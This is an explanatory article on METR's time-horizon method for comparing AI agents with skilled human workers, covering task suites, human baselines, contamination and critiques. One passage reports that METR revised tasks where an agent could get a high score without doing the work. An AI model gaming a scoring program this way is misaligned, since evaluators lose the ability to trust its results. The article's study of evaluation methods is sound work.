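# Measuring AI against skilled human workers: real tasks, human baselines and time horizons

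## Why AI is measured against skilled workers, and the main ways of doing it

Researchers measure AI systems against skilled workers by giving both the same task, such as fixing a bug in a program or analyzing a dataset. Some compare the results, while others time the person and use that time to measure how hard the task is. Employers want these comparisons to decide which work to give to AI, and forecasters want them to estimate when AI could do whole jobs. Many leading AI developers have also committed to basing their safety measures on what their systems can do, so they need tests whose results hold in real-world use.

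Much of this research comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organization that tests AI systems for abilities that could make them dangerous. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an episode of the podcast AXRP recorded in September 2025, METR researcher David Rein explained that METR focuses on these fields because the catastrophic risks that most concern it depend on skill in them, AI developers put a great deal of effort into them, and a program can check many of the answers.

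### Limits of benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking them. A developer runs a model on the whole set and reports the percentage it got right, which depends on the questions as much as on the model. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, of which 80 take a skilled person five minutes and 20 take a month. A model that can do the five-minute tasks and nothing longer would score 80%, and so would a model that can do anything that takes a person up to two weeks, although an employer would find the second far more useful. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the March 2025 announcement of its method, notes in a footnote that a percentage is hard to interpret when the difficulty of the questions bunches at a few levels, or when some of the questions are impossible.

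Benchmarks also become less useful as developers improve their models. Models do badly on a new benchmark at first, but scores eventually reach 100%, or stop a little short because the test itself contains errors. Researchers call this saturation, and it means the test can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. Rein helped write GPQA, a set of science questions at roughly PhD level, and by September 2025 he thought it was mostly saturated.

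To keep a test hard for longer, its builders sometimes try candidate questions on the best models available and keep the ones those models get wrong. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives two well-known examples, HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam. Because this filtering selects for the models' mistakes but not for people's, it makes the models look weaker relative to people than they would on an ordinary sample of questions.

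Scores on different tests are harder still to compare. GPT-2, from 2019, could answer only very simple questions, and a test made of those would be too easy for any model from 2025. Before METR's work, anyone describing progress over several years had to estimate informally how much harder the newer tests were than the older ones. Rein calls this messy because people start from different assumptions about what is hard.

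By early 2025, there was a clear gap between AI models' test scores and their usefulness, which the scores alone could not show. METR observed at the time that the best models outperformed experts on most exam-style problems for a fraction of the cost, yet could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. Models have improved a great deal since then.

### Human time as a common scale

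METR proposed rating each task by how long it takes a skilled person, then finding out how long a task an AI system can complete. Because any task can be timed, a language question that takes a few seconds and a programming job that takes a working day can go on the same scale, as can models released years apart.

The usual way to show that one AI system is smarter than another is to give it problems that fewer people can solve. Rein argues that this approach misses much of what people can do and AI cannot. Models could already solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but still failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein chose time because he wanted a measure that sets expertise aside and comes closer to the number of actions a job requires. The March 2025 announcement similarly says that AI agents seemed to fail more often because they struggled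 to string many steps together than because they lacked the skill for any single step.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objected that a scale based on human time doesn't account for differences in expertise. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation for someone who knows how. The scale rates the two tasks about the same, though far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR leaves expertise out on purpose, but conceded that what the scale does capture is still an open question.

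On METR's tasks, the time a person needs predicts how likely an AI is to succeed. The models of early 2025 succeeded at almost all tasks that took people less than four minutes and at fewer than 10% of those that took more than about four hours. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the paper, described an exception to this pattern in a note on the paper's limitations, published by METR (2026). On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job should roughly follow the hours it takes an engineer, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate, and Kwa did not know why.

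Saturation is a problem for this method too, because any real collection of tasks has an upper limit, even though the scale does not. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its published results that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of describing intellectual work by how long it takes a person appeared in AI forecasting several years before anyone measured those times. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith wrote a report for Coefficient Giving, a funder then called Open Philanthropy, on how much computing power would be enough to match the human brain. To make "match" precise, Carlsmith gave example tasks with time limits. One allowed an hour to read a description of a complex software problem and produce working code. Another allowed a week to review a paper submitted to the journal *Nature*. The limits only helped define the tasks,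 since Carlsmith was estimating computing power and did not plan to time anyone.

Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) explains that a colleague, Ajeya Cotra, was using its estimates to study when it would become feasible to train different kinds of AI system. Cotra's report of the same year introduced the term "effective horizon length", the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives a simpler version for lay readers, in which tasks range from those that need a second of thought, such as telling a cat from a dog in a photograph, through logic puzzles that need minutes, to scientific papers that need months or years. Long tasks should be more expensive to train for, because a million practice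 attempts at an hour-long task cost much more than a million at a one-second task.

Karnofsky also raised the complication that a long task may be a chain of short ones. A model that has learned to read a half-finished essay and add a good next sentence could write a whole essay by repeating that step, without practicing on whole essays.

In 2023, Richard Ngo made a proposal that is closer to present usage. He suggested a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, whereas earlier arguments about when AGI would arrive had treated it as a single threshold. Under Ngo's definition, experts get a fixed time, t, for each task, and an AI that outdoes the majority of them on "most cognitive tasks" counts as a "t-AGI". The time limit applies only to the experts. A one-second AGI would recognize objects and answer trivia questions,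 a one-hour AGI would sit exams and write short articles, and a one-month AGI would write large pieces of software and make scientific discoveries. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs.

METR credits both Ngo and Cotra. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, says in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that its current use of "horizon" follows Ngo's work more closely than Cotra's. Cotra's horizon concerns the cost of training a model, while METR's concerns what a finished model can do.

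Ngo had offered a definition and some guesses. Kwa and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in March 2025, turned a narrower version of the idea into a measurement. They replaced "most cognitive tasks" with 170 software and research tasks, ranging in length from one second to 30 hours. They asked whether, and how often, an AI system met a set standard, rather than whether it beat most experts. They drew on more than 800 timed attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours of work.

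### Basic terms

An AI agent is an AI model together with tools and a program, called a scaffold, that lets it work through a task in many steps. The agent might run a command, read the output and decide what to try next, until it submits an answer. A task suite is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers measure agents and people. A human baseline is a timed attempt at one of those tasks by a skilled person, called the baseliner. Researchers calculate the task's human time from the successful baselines, usually with the geometric mean, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is.

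In one task in METR's suite, for example, the baseliner must write a short program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. The human time for this task is 56 minutes. An AI agent attempts the same task about eight times, and a scoring program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. If the agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, it has a 75% success rate on a 56-minute task.

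The researchers repeat this across the suite. The agent typically succeeds at nearly all the short tasks and few of the long ones, and the researchers fit a curve to the decline. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the curve predicts a given chance of success, usually 50%. If an agent succeeds at nine in ten of the ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and one in ten of the day-long tasks, its 50% time horizon is about two hours. Its 80% time horizon is shorter, because it succeeds that often only on easier tasks.

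### A horizon is not a running time

In December 2025 METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, at about 4 hours 49 minutes. This figure expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs to do it. Many readers mistakenly think it means that the AI can work for nearly five hours before it stops or goes wrong.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its results, corrects this misreading. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they have less to look up and often write a program in one go where a person would use trial and error. An agent with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in about an hour.

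An agent can also run for a long time without having a long horizon. METR gives the example of 1,000 mathematics problems that each take a person an hour. An agent could work on them for days, but METR counts this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one problem at the same time. Karnofsky's essay built from single sentences raises the same issue. For METR, a long task is one that can't easily be split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault that can be understood only by knowing the earlier ones.

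An agent with a four-hour horizon should fail about half the time on four-hour tasks, so a manager can't hand them over and leave the agent unsupervised. Shorter tasks carry risk too. Kwa notes that some work, where reliability is critical and errors are hard to spot, is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

The result also depends on which workers the AI is compared with. METR's baseliners are skilled but low-context, meaning that they are new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire. A high-context worker, who already knows the project well, would often do the same job faster. A four-hour task on METR's scale may therefore take an experienced employee much less time.

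### Four kinds of comparison

Time horizons are one of four ways researchers compare AI with skilled workers. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent can complete with a given probability. Its great advantage is that it covers a wide range of ability. Kwa and colleagues placed GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, on the same graph as models that complete tasks that take people several hours.

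Another approach is to have someone qualified judge finished work by both an AI and a professional, to see whether a client or colleague would accept the AI's work in place of the professional's. Kwa and colleagues tried this on a small scale with real issues from METR's own code. The people who maintain the code scored solutions from AI agents and outside contractors as they would score a colleague's: 0 if the solution needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before they could use it, 0.75 if they had only quibbles, and 1 if they could use it as it stood. On one issue, the AI's attempts all scored 0, and a contractor who worked for 113 minutes scored 0.25. Judges who had seen only the AI's attempts would not have known that a paid professional also fell short. METR has since found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges the whole of their work than when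 a program scores it.

Researchers can also fix the budget and compare how far people and AI agents get with the same time or money. In RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that METR also used in its suite, each human expert had eight hours to score as high as they could. One task is to make a training program run as fast as possible, which has no single correct answer. The winner can depend on the size of the budget. According to the AI Futures Project, METR's 2025 results showed that people usually did better on a hard task when they had more time, whereas the agents' scores leveled off.

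The last method measures how often agents succeed at the work a company's own staff give them, rather than at test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) put the agents' success rate on its researchers' tasks at 46% in October, up from 23% in March, for work that would take a person an estimated two to four hours. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives some idea of how the company measures this. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and an estimate of how long a person would take was used as the measure of difficulty. Among successful tasks of four to eight hours, more than half had needed a person to step in at least once.

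OpenAI's 46% and METR's time horizons measure different things, so the 46% is not equivalent to a time horizon of about three hours, and it doesn't conflict with METR's warning in the same year about measurements above 16 hours. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear goals that a program can check, and METR has timed people on most of them. OpenAI's figures cover whatever tasks its researchers chose to delegate that month, inside a large organization with its own code and habits, and the human times are estimates.

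## Choosing the tasks

How long a task takes a human only roughly predicts whether an AI agent will succeed at it. Kwa and colleagues found that models' success rates vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a time horizon depends partly on which tasks are in the suite. METR has to decide what kinds of work to include and how much of each.

### What counts as a task

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified so that they are fair to both the baseliner and the AI agent, since both start with no knowledge of the project. According to Kwa and colleagues, each task in the largest of METR's collections consists of written instructions, usually no longer than a few paragraphs, and starting materials such as code, data or documentation. An agent can do all of these tasks by typing commands and editing text, without a mouse. METR confirmed that every task in the first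 suite was possible by having at least one person complete it.

A program must also be able to score the result, because testing one model takes roughly a thousand runs and marking them by hand would be slow and expensive. This excludes a lot of ordinary work. Rein pointed out on AXRP, for example, that it is very hard to write a program that checks whether a short story is good.

Each task also has to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks. METR applies the same rule to searching a ten-million-word text for a few facts, because a team could divide up the search. If METR added up the hours, an agent that could solve one-hour problems would appear to have a thousand-hour horizon, even if it had never kept track of a long series of steps that each depend on the last.

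Rein described a trade-off between testing models on simple puzzles and on real jobs. Puzzles can isolate a particular skill, but it is hard to tell what a good score means for practical work. Results on real jobs are easier to interpret. SWE-bench, for example, uses actual problem reports from open-source software, so a success means that the model fixed something a programmer had needed to fix. Rein leans toward realism, because models are so inconsistent that narrow puzzles may never give a precise picture of what they can do. But realistic tasks are expensive. In September 2025 Rein said that creating tasks was more costly and difficult than any other part of the work, including paying people to attempt them.

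METR did not try to make its tasks as hard as possible. Kwa and colleagues say that a person with a few years of experience in the field should be able to do most of them. But in METR's January 2026 note on the method's limitations, Kwa acknowledged that METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. This could bias the selection for or against the models, even though METR tries to be fair.

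### The three sources

METR takes its tasks from three collections: Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks (HCAST) and RE-Bench. Kwa and colleagues give these examples of what people do in different lengths of time:

| Human time | Task | Collection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Choose the shell script from four file names: run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md | SWAA |
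| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | HCAST |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation | HCAST |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between formats, inferring the rules from examples | HCAST |
| 8 hours | Speed up a program that tests trading strategies, aiming for 30 times faster, by writing custom code for a graphics chip | HCAST |

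SWAA contains 66 single-step tasks that take between one and 30 seconds. METR created it because the shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute and GPT-3 failed all of them, which left no way to measure the oldest models. Some SWAA tasks are multiple-choice decisions, such as which team at a company should investigate an alert. Others involve filling in a single missing word of code or doing simple arithmetic. METR's staff wrote 71 tasks without running any model on them, then dropped those that more than one baseliner failed. GPT-2 succeeded 40% of the time, though guessing would give 25% on some of the multiple-choice questions.

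Kwa concedes that SWAA is lower in quality than some ordinary benchmarks of easy questions. He argues that this matters little for the long-run trend, since the slope is similar whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. Most SWAA tasks take under 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take over four minutes, so METR can't measure horizons well between those lengths.

HCAST supplies nearly all the tasks longer than a minute. They cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. According to *Think Fast* (2026), a study that reused some of HCAST's tasks, the full collection has 189 tasks in 78 families. METR's first suite used 97 of them.

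RE-Bench is the set of eight-hour machine-learning problems that METR also uses to compare people and agents at different time budgets. In one problem, the expert or agent gets a language model whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, are in the wrong order, and must restore as much of the model's performance as possible. In another, they must find the best settings for a large training run but can experiment only on much smaller ones.

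### From 170 tasks to 228

Early in 2026, METR replaced its first suite with a larger one, called Time Horizon 1.1.

| | First suite (March 2025) | Time Horizon 1.1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed on people | 6 | 5 |

METR added 73 HCAST tasks that had since passed its quality checks. It removed 15 tasks and revised another 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring program had errors, or an agent could get a high score without doing the work. The new suite has 31 long tasks, more than twice as many as before, and none is longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the human time for the rest.

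Changing the task suite changed the results for the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Progress looked faster because older models' horizons fell and newer ones' rose, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR had also switched software for running the tests, but it attributes most of the change to the tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

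### Few long tasks, and many similar ones

To find the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that are too hard for the agent as well as tasks it can do. By early 2026, METR was running out of hard ones. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there was little evidence of the limit of its ability. Adding long tasks helps narrow the interval. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end was 4.4 times the estimate with METR's first suite and 2.3 times with its second, which had more long tasks.

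Even in the middle of the range, a few tasks can strongly affect the result. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay about the first suite, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task between two and four hours long. The suite had only six tasks of that length, mostly cybersecurity contests in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. The essay suggests that the model may have failed because AI developers were being cautious about hacking skills at the time. It also suggests that a developer could lengthen its model's measured horizon by training it on such contests. The explanation for the failures is a guess, but six tasks mostly from one field are too few to show how a model handles three-hour work in general.

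The suite is also less varied than its number of tasks suggests. The 228 tasks belong to about 80 families of one to 20 tasks each. In one family, the agent has to construct crossword puzzles of different sizes, such as three by three and five by five. An agent that can make one can probably make the others, so each extra crossword adds little information.

METR allows for this by giving each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of one quarter, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks instead of 16. In a March 2026 analysis of its statistical choices, METR still says task selection is probably the largest source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of two in either direction.

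### Public and private tasks

METR keeps most of its tasks secret so that AI developers don't train on them, by accident or on purpose. About 15% of the second suite is public: one SWAA task, 28 from HCAST and all five from RE-Bench. METR asks developers not to train on these. To see whether the public tasks were inflating its results, METR recalculated the horizons without them. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, some up and some down, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

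Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 100% on four RE-Bench tasks, with success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Opus 4.6 scored 100% on three of those tasks and 86% on the other.

METR asked Anthropic about this, and Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. METR considers the scores legitimate. The goal of each RE-Bench task is to get the best possible result on some measure, such as speed, and Opus 4.6 also did very well on other tasks of this kind described in Anthropic's documentation for the model. METR suspects that the 40% drop simply shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a horizon. This is plausible, but since every RE-Bench task is public, METR's comparison can't separate skill at this kind of problem from familiarity with these particular problems.

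In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the contamination is more widespread. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST families in the first suite and looked up how the HCAST paper had rated their contamination risk. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. A model that has memorized some of the answers would do better only on those tasks, which makes its successes hard to interpret.

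Witkin's count is hard to compare with METR's because Witkin counted task families in the first suite, while METR counted individual tasks in the second. But if Witkin is right, some tasks with solutions online were still in the suite after METR removed the public ones, so METR's check would have missed their effect.

### Messy tasks

Besides task length, METR has studied what it calls messiness, meaning features of real work that tests tend to lack. Kwa and colleagues list five ways their tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every task. None involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake heavily. The environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

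To measure the effect, METR drew up 16 messiness factors, such as a changing environment, hidden scoring criteria, and the risk that an early mistake could do permanent damage. Two contractors and a researcher recorded which factors applied to each HCAST and RE-Bench task, and each task's score was the number that applied. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

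Agents succeeded less often on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict, by about 8 percentage points for each additional messiness factor. Yet they improved at about the same rate on messy and clean tasks. Among tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and cleaner halves. Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on the messier tasks was leveling off.

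However, messiness is hard to define. Rein said on AXRP that one colleague would call none of METR's tasks messy, because they all come with instructions and a program checks whether the agent succeeded. Kwa and colleagues also warn that they chose factors they expected to be hard for the models of the time, so the scores may be less useful for much older or newer models.

One METR experiment shows how unpredictable the effect of making a task messier can be. The original task was to find a fact in the "AR report", which was stored among other files. People took 24 minutes, and OpenAI's o1 model succeeded 34% of the time. METR then made the task messier by giving the files and folders meaningless names and no longer saying which report to look in. People now took 53 minutes, but o1's success rate rose to 50%. The original instructions had the name slightly wrong, as the report was actually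 called the "ARA report". o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing and guessed. When it had no name to search for, it looked more widely.

### Are the tasks too artificial?

Witkin argues that the suite is too artificial to show whether AI could soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Much of the evidence comes from METR's own paper, including the five differences it lists between test tasks and real ones. On the messiest half of the tasks, which Witkin takes to be the most realistic, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks METR should arguably have made this its main result, and that the graph would then have had much less influence.

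In the November 2026 critique *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam attributes the problem to automatic scoring. If a program has to judge success, test builders will tend to choose clear-cut tasks, even within computer science.

METR concedes most of this. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work and says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate every job. In the METR note, Kwa adds that developers can train on any task that a program can score. A test that didn't overstate real-world ability at all would have to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is hard. Kwa and colleagues had already warned that tests like HCAST might not be enough to forecast what AI can do in the real world.

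METR still defends the trend. It argues that artificial tasks may make every model's horizon too long, but that the rate of growth will be right as long as they inflate horizons by a similar factor each year. The messiness study supports this, since success rose at similar rates on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks.

The 30% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because messier tasks in the suite also tend to be longer. Models do worse on long tasks anyway, so messiness accounts for only part of the low scores. The figure also comes from models released by the spring of 2025. METR's reply is limited too, because no task had a messiness score above 8 out of 16. The study therefore compared clean tasks with slightly less clean ones, and can't show whether AI is improving as quickly at work that would score 12 or 15.

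Witkin and a reader also debated how much to conclude from the graph, in the comments under his essay on Transformer, a publication that covers AI. The reader argued that the graph clearly contains some information, so it should change people's views at least a little, and asked critics to predict exactly where the results would fail to carry over. Witkin answered that it shouldn't change their views at all, because there is too much noise to tell how much or how fast AI is improving. He accepted that the graph is decent evidence that AI is getting better at software engineering, but said that hardly anyone doubted this.

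METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

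## Timing skilled people on the same tasks

METR gets the human time for most of its tasks by paying people to do them and timing the work. Errors in those times carry over to the models' time horizons. If every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon would be twice as long too.

### How a baseline works

For the HCAST tasks, METR hires contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues report that the contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and that most went to a university in the world's top 100. METR tries to give people tasks in their own field, though it doesn't expect every match to be good.

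Contractors work in the same computing environment as AI agents, with the same written instructions and generally the same tools, and try to reach a target score as quickly as possible. They may not use AI on these tasks. METR records their screens and audio so reviewers can catch cheating.

According to Witkin, contractors earn $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. A contractor who succeeds gets a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time that all baseliners spent on the task. The fastest gets a further bonus, calculated the same way but at the full hourly rate. If the average was two hours, someone earning $80 an hour would get an extra $80 for succeeding and another $160 for being the fastest.

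An attempt counts toward the human time only if the contractor reaches the target score and follows the rules. Of the more than 800 baselines for METR's first suite, 558 were on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and 286 of those (51%) succeeded. An appendix to the same paper gives the number of HCAST and RE-Bench baselines as about 460, which would make the success rate 62%.

RE-Bench tasks have a fixed time limit of eight hours, so METR rates each one as eight hours long. An AI agent passes a task if it matches the average score of the people who worked on it for seven to nine hours. These people could use AI tools, so the pass mark may be higher than they would have reached without them.

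METR's own employees do the SWAA tasks, which last only seconds. The contractors' usual setup can add tens of seconds to a recorded time, so METR built a web app with a more accurate timer. The clock starts after the employee has read the general instructions and stops when they choose an answer. They get one try at a multiple-choice question but can keep trying on a fill-in-the-blank question. Of 249 SWAA attempts, 236 succeeded.

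Some of the recorded time has little to do with the difficulty of the task. METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines to see how people spent their time. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, and more than a quarter looking up things they had once known, such as how to set up a particular kind of network connection.

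### Combining the attempts

When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. Kwa and colleagues did this with baselines of 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of these four times, which is about 33 minutes. The ordinary average is 46 minutes, because the two slow attempts pull it up.

The geometric mean suits these data because people's times tend to differ by a multiple rather than by a fixed number of minutes. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, which is twice the shorter time and half the longer one. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts AI success better than the ordinary average.

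The four times in the example come from four different tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a part of SWE-bench whose problems annotators had sorted by how long each should take to fix. METR used the tasks to check those estimates. The annotators put all four under 15 minutes, which METR converted to a typical time of 3.9 minutes, but METR's contractors took about eight times as long. The estimate was much closer on two tasks that the annotators put at one to four hours, where METR's figure was 120 minutes and the contractors' time was 132.

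The annotators had in mind an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, so their estimates weren't necessarily wrong. But underestimating the time for short tasks more than for long ones can make progress look faster than it was, because weaker models succeed mainly on short tasks and their horizons come out too short. Kwa and colleagues think this may be why horizons doubled in about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own suite.

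METR also uses estimates when nobody has attempted a task or nobody has succeeded. In the first suite, 21 of 169 human times were estimates. In the second, most of the longest tasks have only estimates. Researchers base these estimates on similar tasks that people have completed and on trial runs that didn't follow the strict rules for baselines.

Researchers rely more on estimated times when they calculate horizons from other organizations' benchmarks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers some benchmarks where people attempted every task, some with human data for only a sample of tasks or with approximate times, and some with only estimates. Witkin argued in a comment on Transformer that these benchmarks do little to confirm METR's trend, since many of their times are annotators' guesses.

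### Leaving out failures

METR ignores failed attempts for two reasons. Using them properly would require enough attempts at each task to estimate how the chance of success rises with time, which would be expensive. Many people also failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI, such as boredom, interruptions or lacking the right expertise. The way contractors were paid contributed to these failures, because someone who was stuck could often earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to another task.

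But leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish, in two and three hours, and the others give up but would have needed ten hours each. METR would rate the task at about 2.4 hours, while the geometric mean of all four times would be about 4.9 hours.

Kwa and colleagues are less confident in the human times for long tasks, because people often succeed in fewer than half of their attempts at them. They suspect that these times are too low. If so, METR is understating the time horizons of the strongest models, and possibly how fast AI is improving.

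The failures also make it hard to measure human performance on the suite. METR calculated its contractors' 50% time horizon in the same way as an AI's and got about 90 minutes, although it had paid them for up to eight hours per task. That is less than the 110 minutes in the same paper for OpenAI's o3. METR thinks the human figure is artificially low because so many contractors gave up early, and warns against comparing it directly with a model's.

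The blog post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* measures models against human success rates instead of a fixed 50%. Its author acknowledged that the resulting horizons are very sensitive to the human baselines, and that METR needs better ones. But a stronger human baseline moved the projected date for AI to match people only from early to late 2026.

### How much the times vary

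Even successful attempts vary a lot in how long they take. In its March 2026 analysis, METR estimated that 80% of single attempts take between about a third and three times a task's true length. For researchers' estimates of task length, the range is about a quarter to four times the true length.

METR can't observe a task's true length, so it used tasks that several people had completed to infer how much their times vary around it. It assumed that each person's time is the true length multiplied by a random factor whose logarithm follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that logarithm was 0.78 for a single attempt. For estimates it was 1.05, based on tasks where a researcher had estimated the length before anyone was timed.

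Averaging reduces the spread. With *n* successful baselines, the standard deviation falls to 0.78/√*n*. For a task whose true length is one hour, METR's figures imply these ranges:

| Source of the human time | Range containing 80% of results |
|---|---|
| One successful baseline | 22 minutes to 2 hours 43 minutes |
| Three successful baselines | 34 minutes to 1 hour 47 minutes |
| A researcher's estimate | 16 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes |

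These ranges are probably too narrow, because they leave out the people who never finished.

Some tasks rank among the longest because the people timed on them happened to be slow, or because a researcher overestimated the time needed. METR therefore thinks the times for most of its longest tasks are too high, which would make the strongest models' time horizons too long. Leaving out people's failed attempts has the opposite effect, which METR had not yet modelled.

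*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on November 29, 2026, recalculated METR's time horizons to allow for failed attempts, tasks with few baselines and tasks where nobody had succeeded. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Allowing for the uncertainty in human times also made the confidence intervals 14% wider. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

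The doubling time is stable because it depends on the ratio between horizons. If one model's horizon rises by 28% and a later model's by 47%, the gap between them grows by about a fifth of a doubling, which makes little difference over several years of growth.

The length of each horizon is much less certain, because people differ so much in speed. If METR's baseliners as a group were unusually fast or slow, by about as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A model with a measured horizon of four hours could then have a true horizon of less than two hours or more than nine.

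METR may have given its harder tasks to its stronger baseliners, which could bias the doubling time too. Stronger baseliners would finish faster, so the harder tasks would look too short, and so would the horizons of the newest models. Suppose measured horizons rose from 10 minutes to 160 over two years, doubling every six months. If the second figure should have been 320 minutes, horizons really doubled every 4.8 months. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this bias and asked METR for it.

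### Contractors and maintainers

How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the project. Kwa and colleagues compared AI agents with outside contractors on issues from METR's own code. The code's maintainers had fixed the same issues, so comparing their times with the contractors' shows how large the difference can be. The maintainers scored both the contractors' and the agents' solutions from 0 to 1.

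| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Difference | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 76 min | 1 |
| Correct the weights in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 93 min | 0.25 |
| Fix one part of a two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min | 64 min | 1 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 88 min | 0.75 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long. Much of the extra time went to learning the tools and methods METR used. The lowest ratio understates the extra time needed, because that contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could use it.

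Applying these ratios to all work would be a mistake, because only four issues have times for both groups, and the maintainers needed five minutes for three of them. In each case the contractor took 64 to 93 minutes longer, which looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the code than a constant multiple of the maintainer's time. If so, the ratio would be much smaller for a job that takes a maintainer a full day, although a longer job might also require learning more of the code.

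The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Agents failed all 30 attempts at adding comments to ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes. METR's tests suggested that agents should nearly always succeed at tasks that short. The models tested could not reliably do tasks that take a person an hour and a half, so the contractor's time of 93 minutes was a better guide. But the agents failed for a different reason from the contractors, because they knew the tools but had trouble working within a large body of code.

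The result fits METR's description of its baseliners as low-context workers, who take longer than experts doing similar work in their own jobs. But Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the times shorter. METR has no estimate of how far the two effects offset each other.

### Witkin's objections

Witkin considers the baselines a more serious weakness than the artificial tasks. The HCAST team had 140 people make 563 attempts, recruiting them mainly through METR employees' professional contacts. Witkin calculates that this left each task in METR's first suite with about three successful attempts, many by the same people. Witkin calls it "unscientific in the extreme" to generalize from so few people in one social network to all software engineers.

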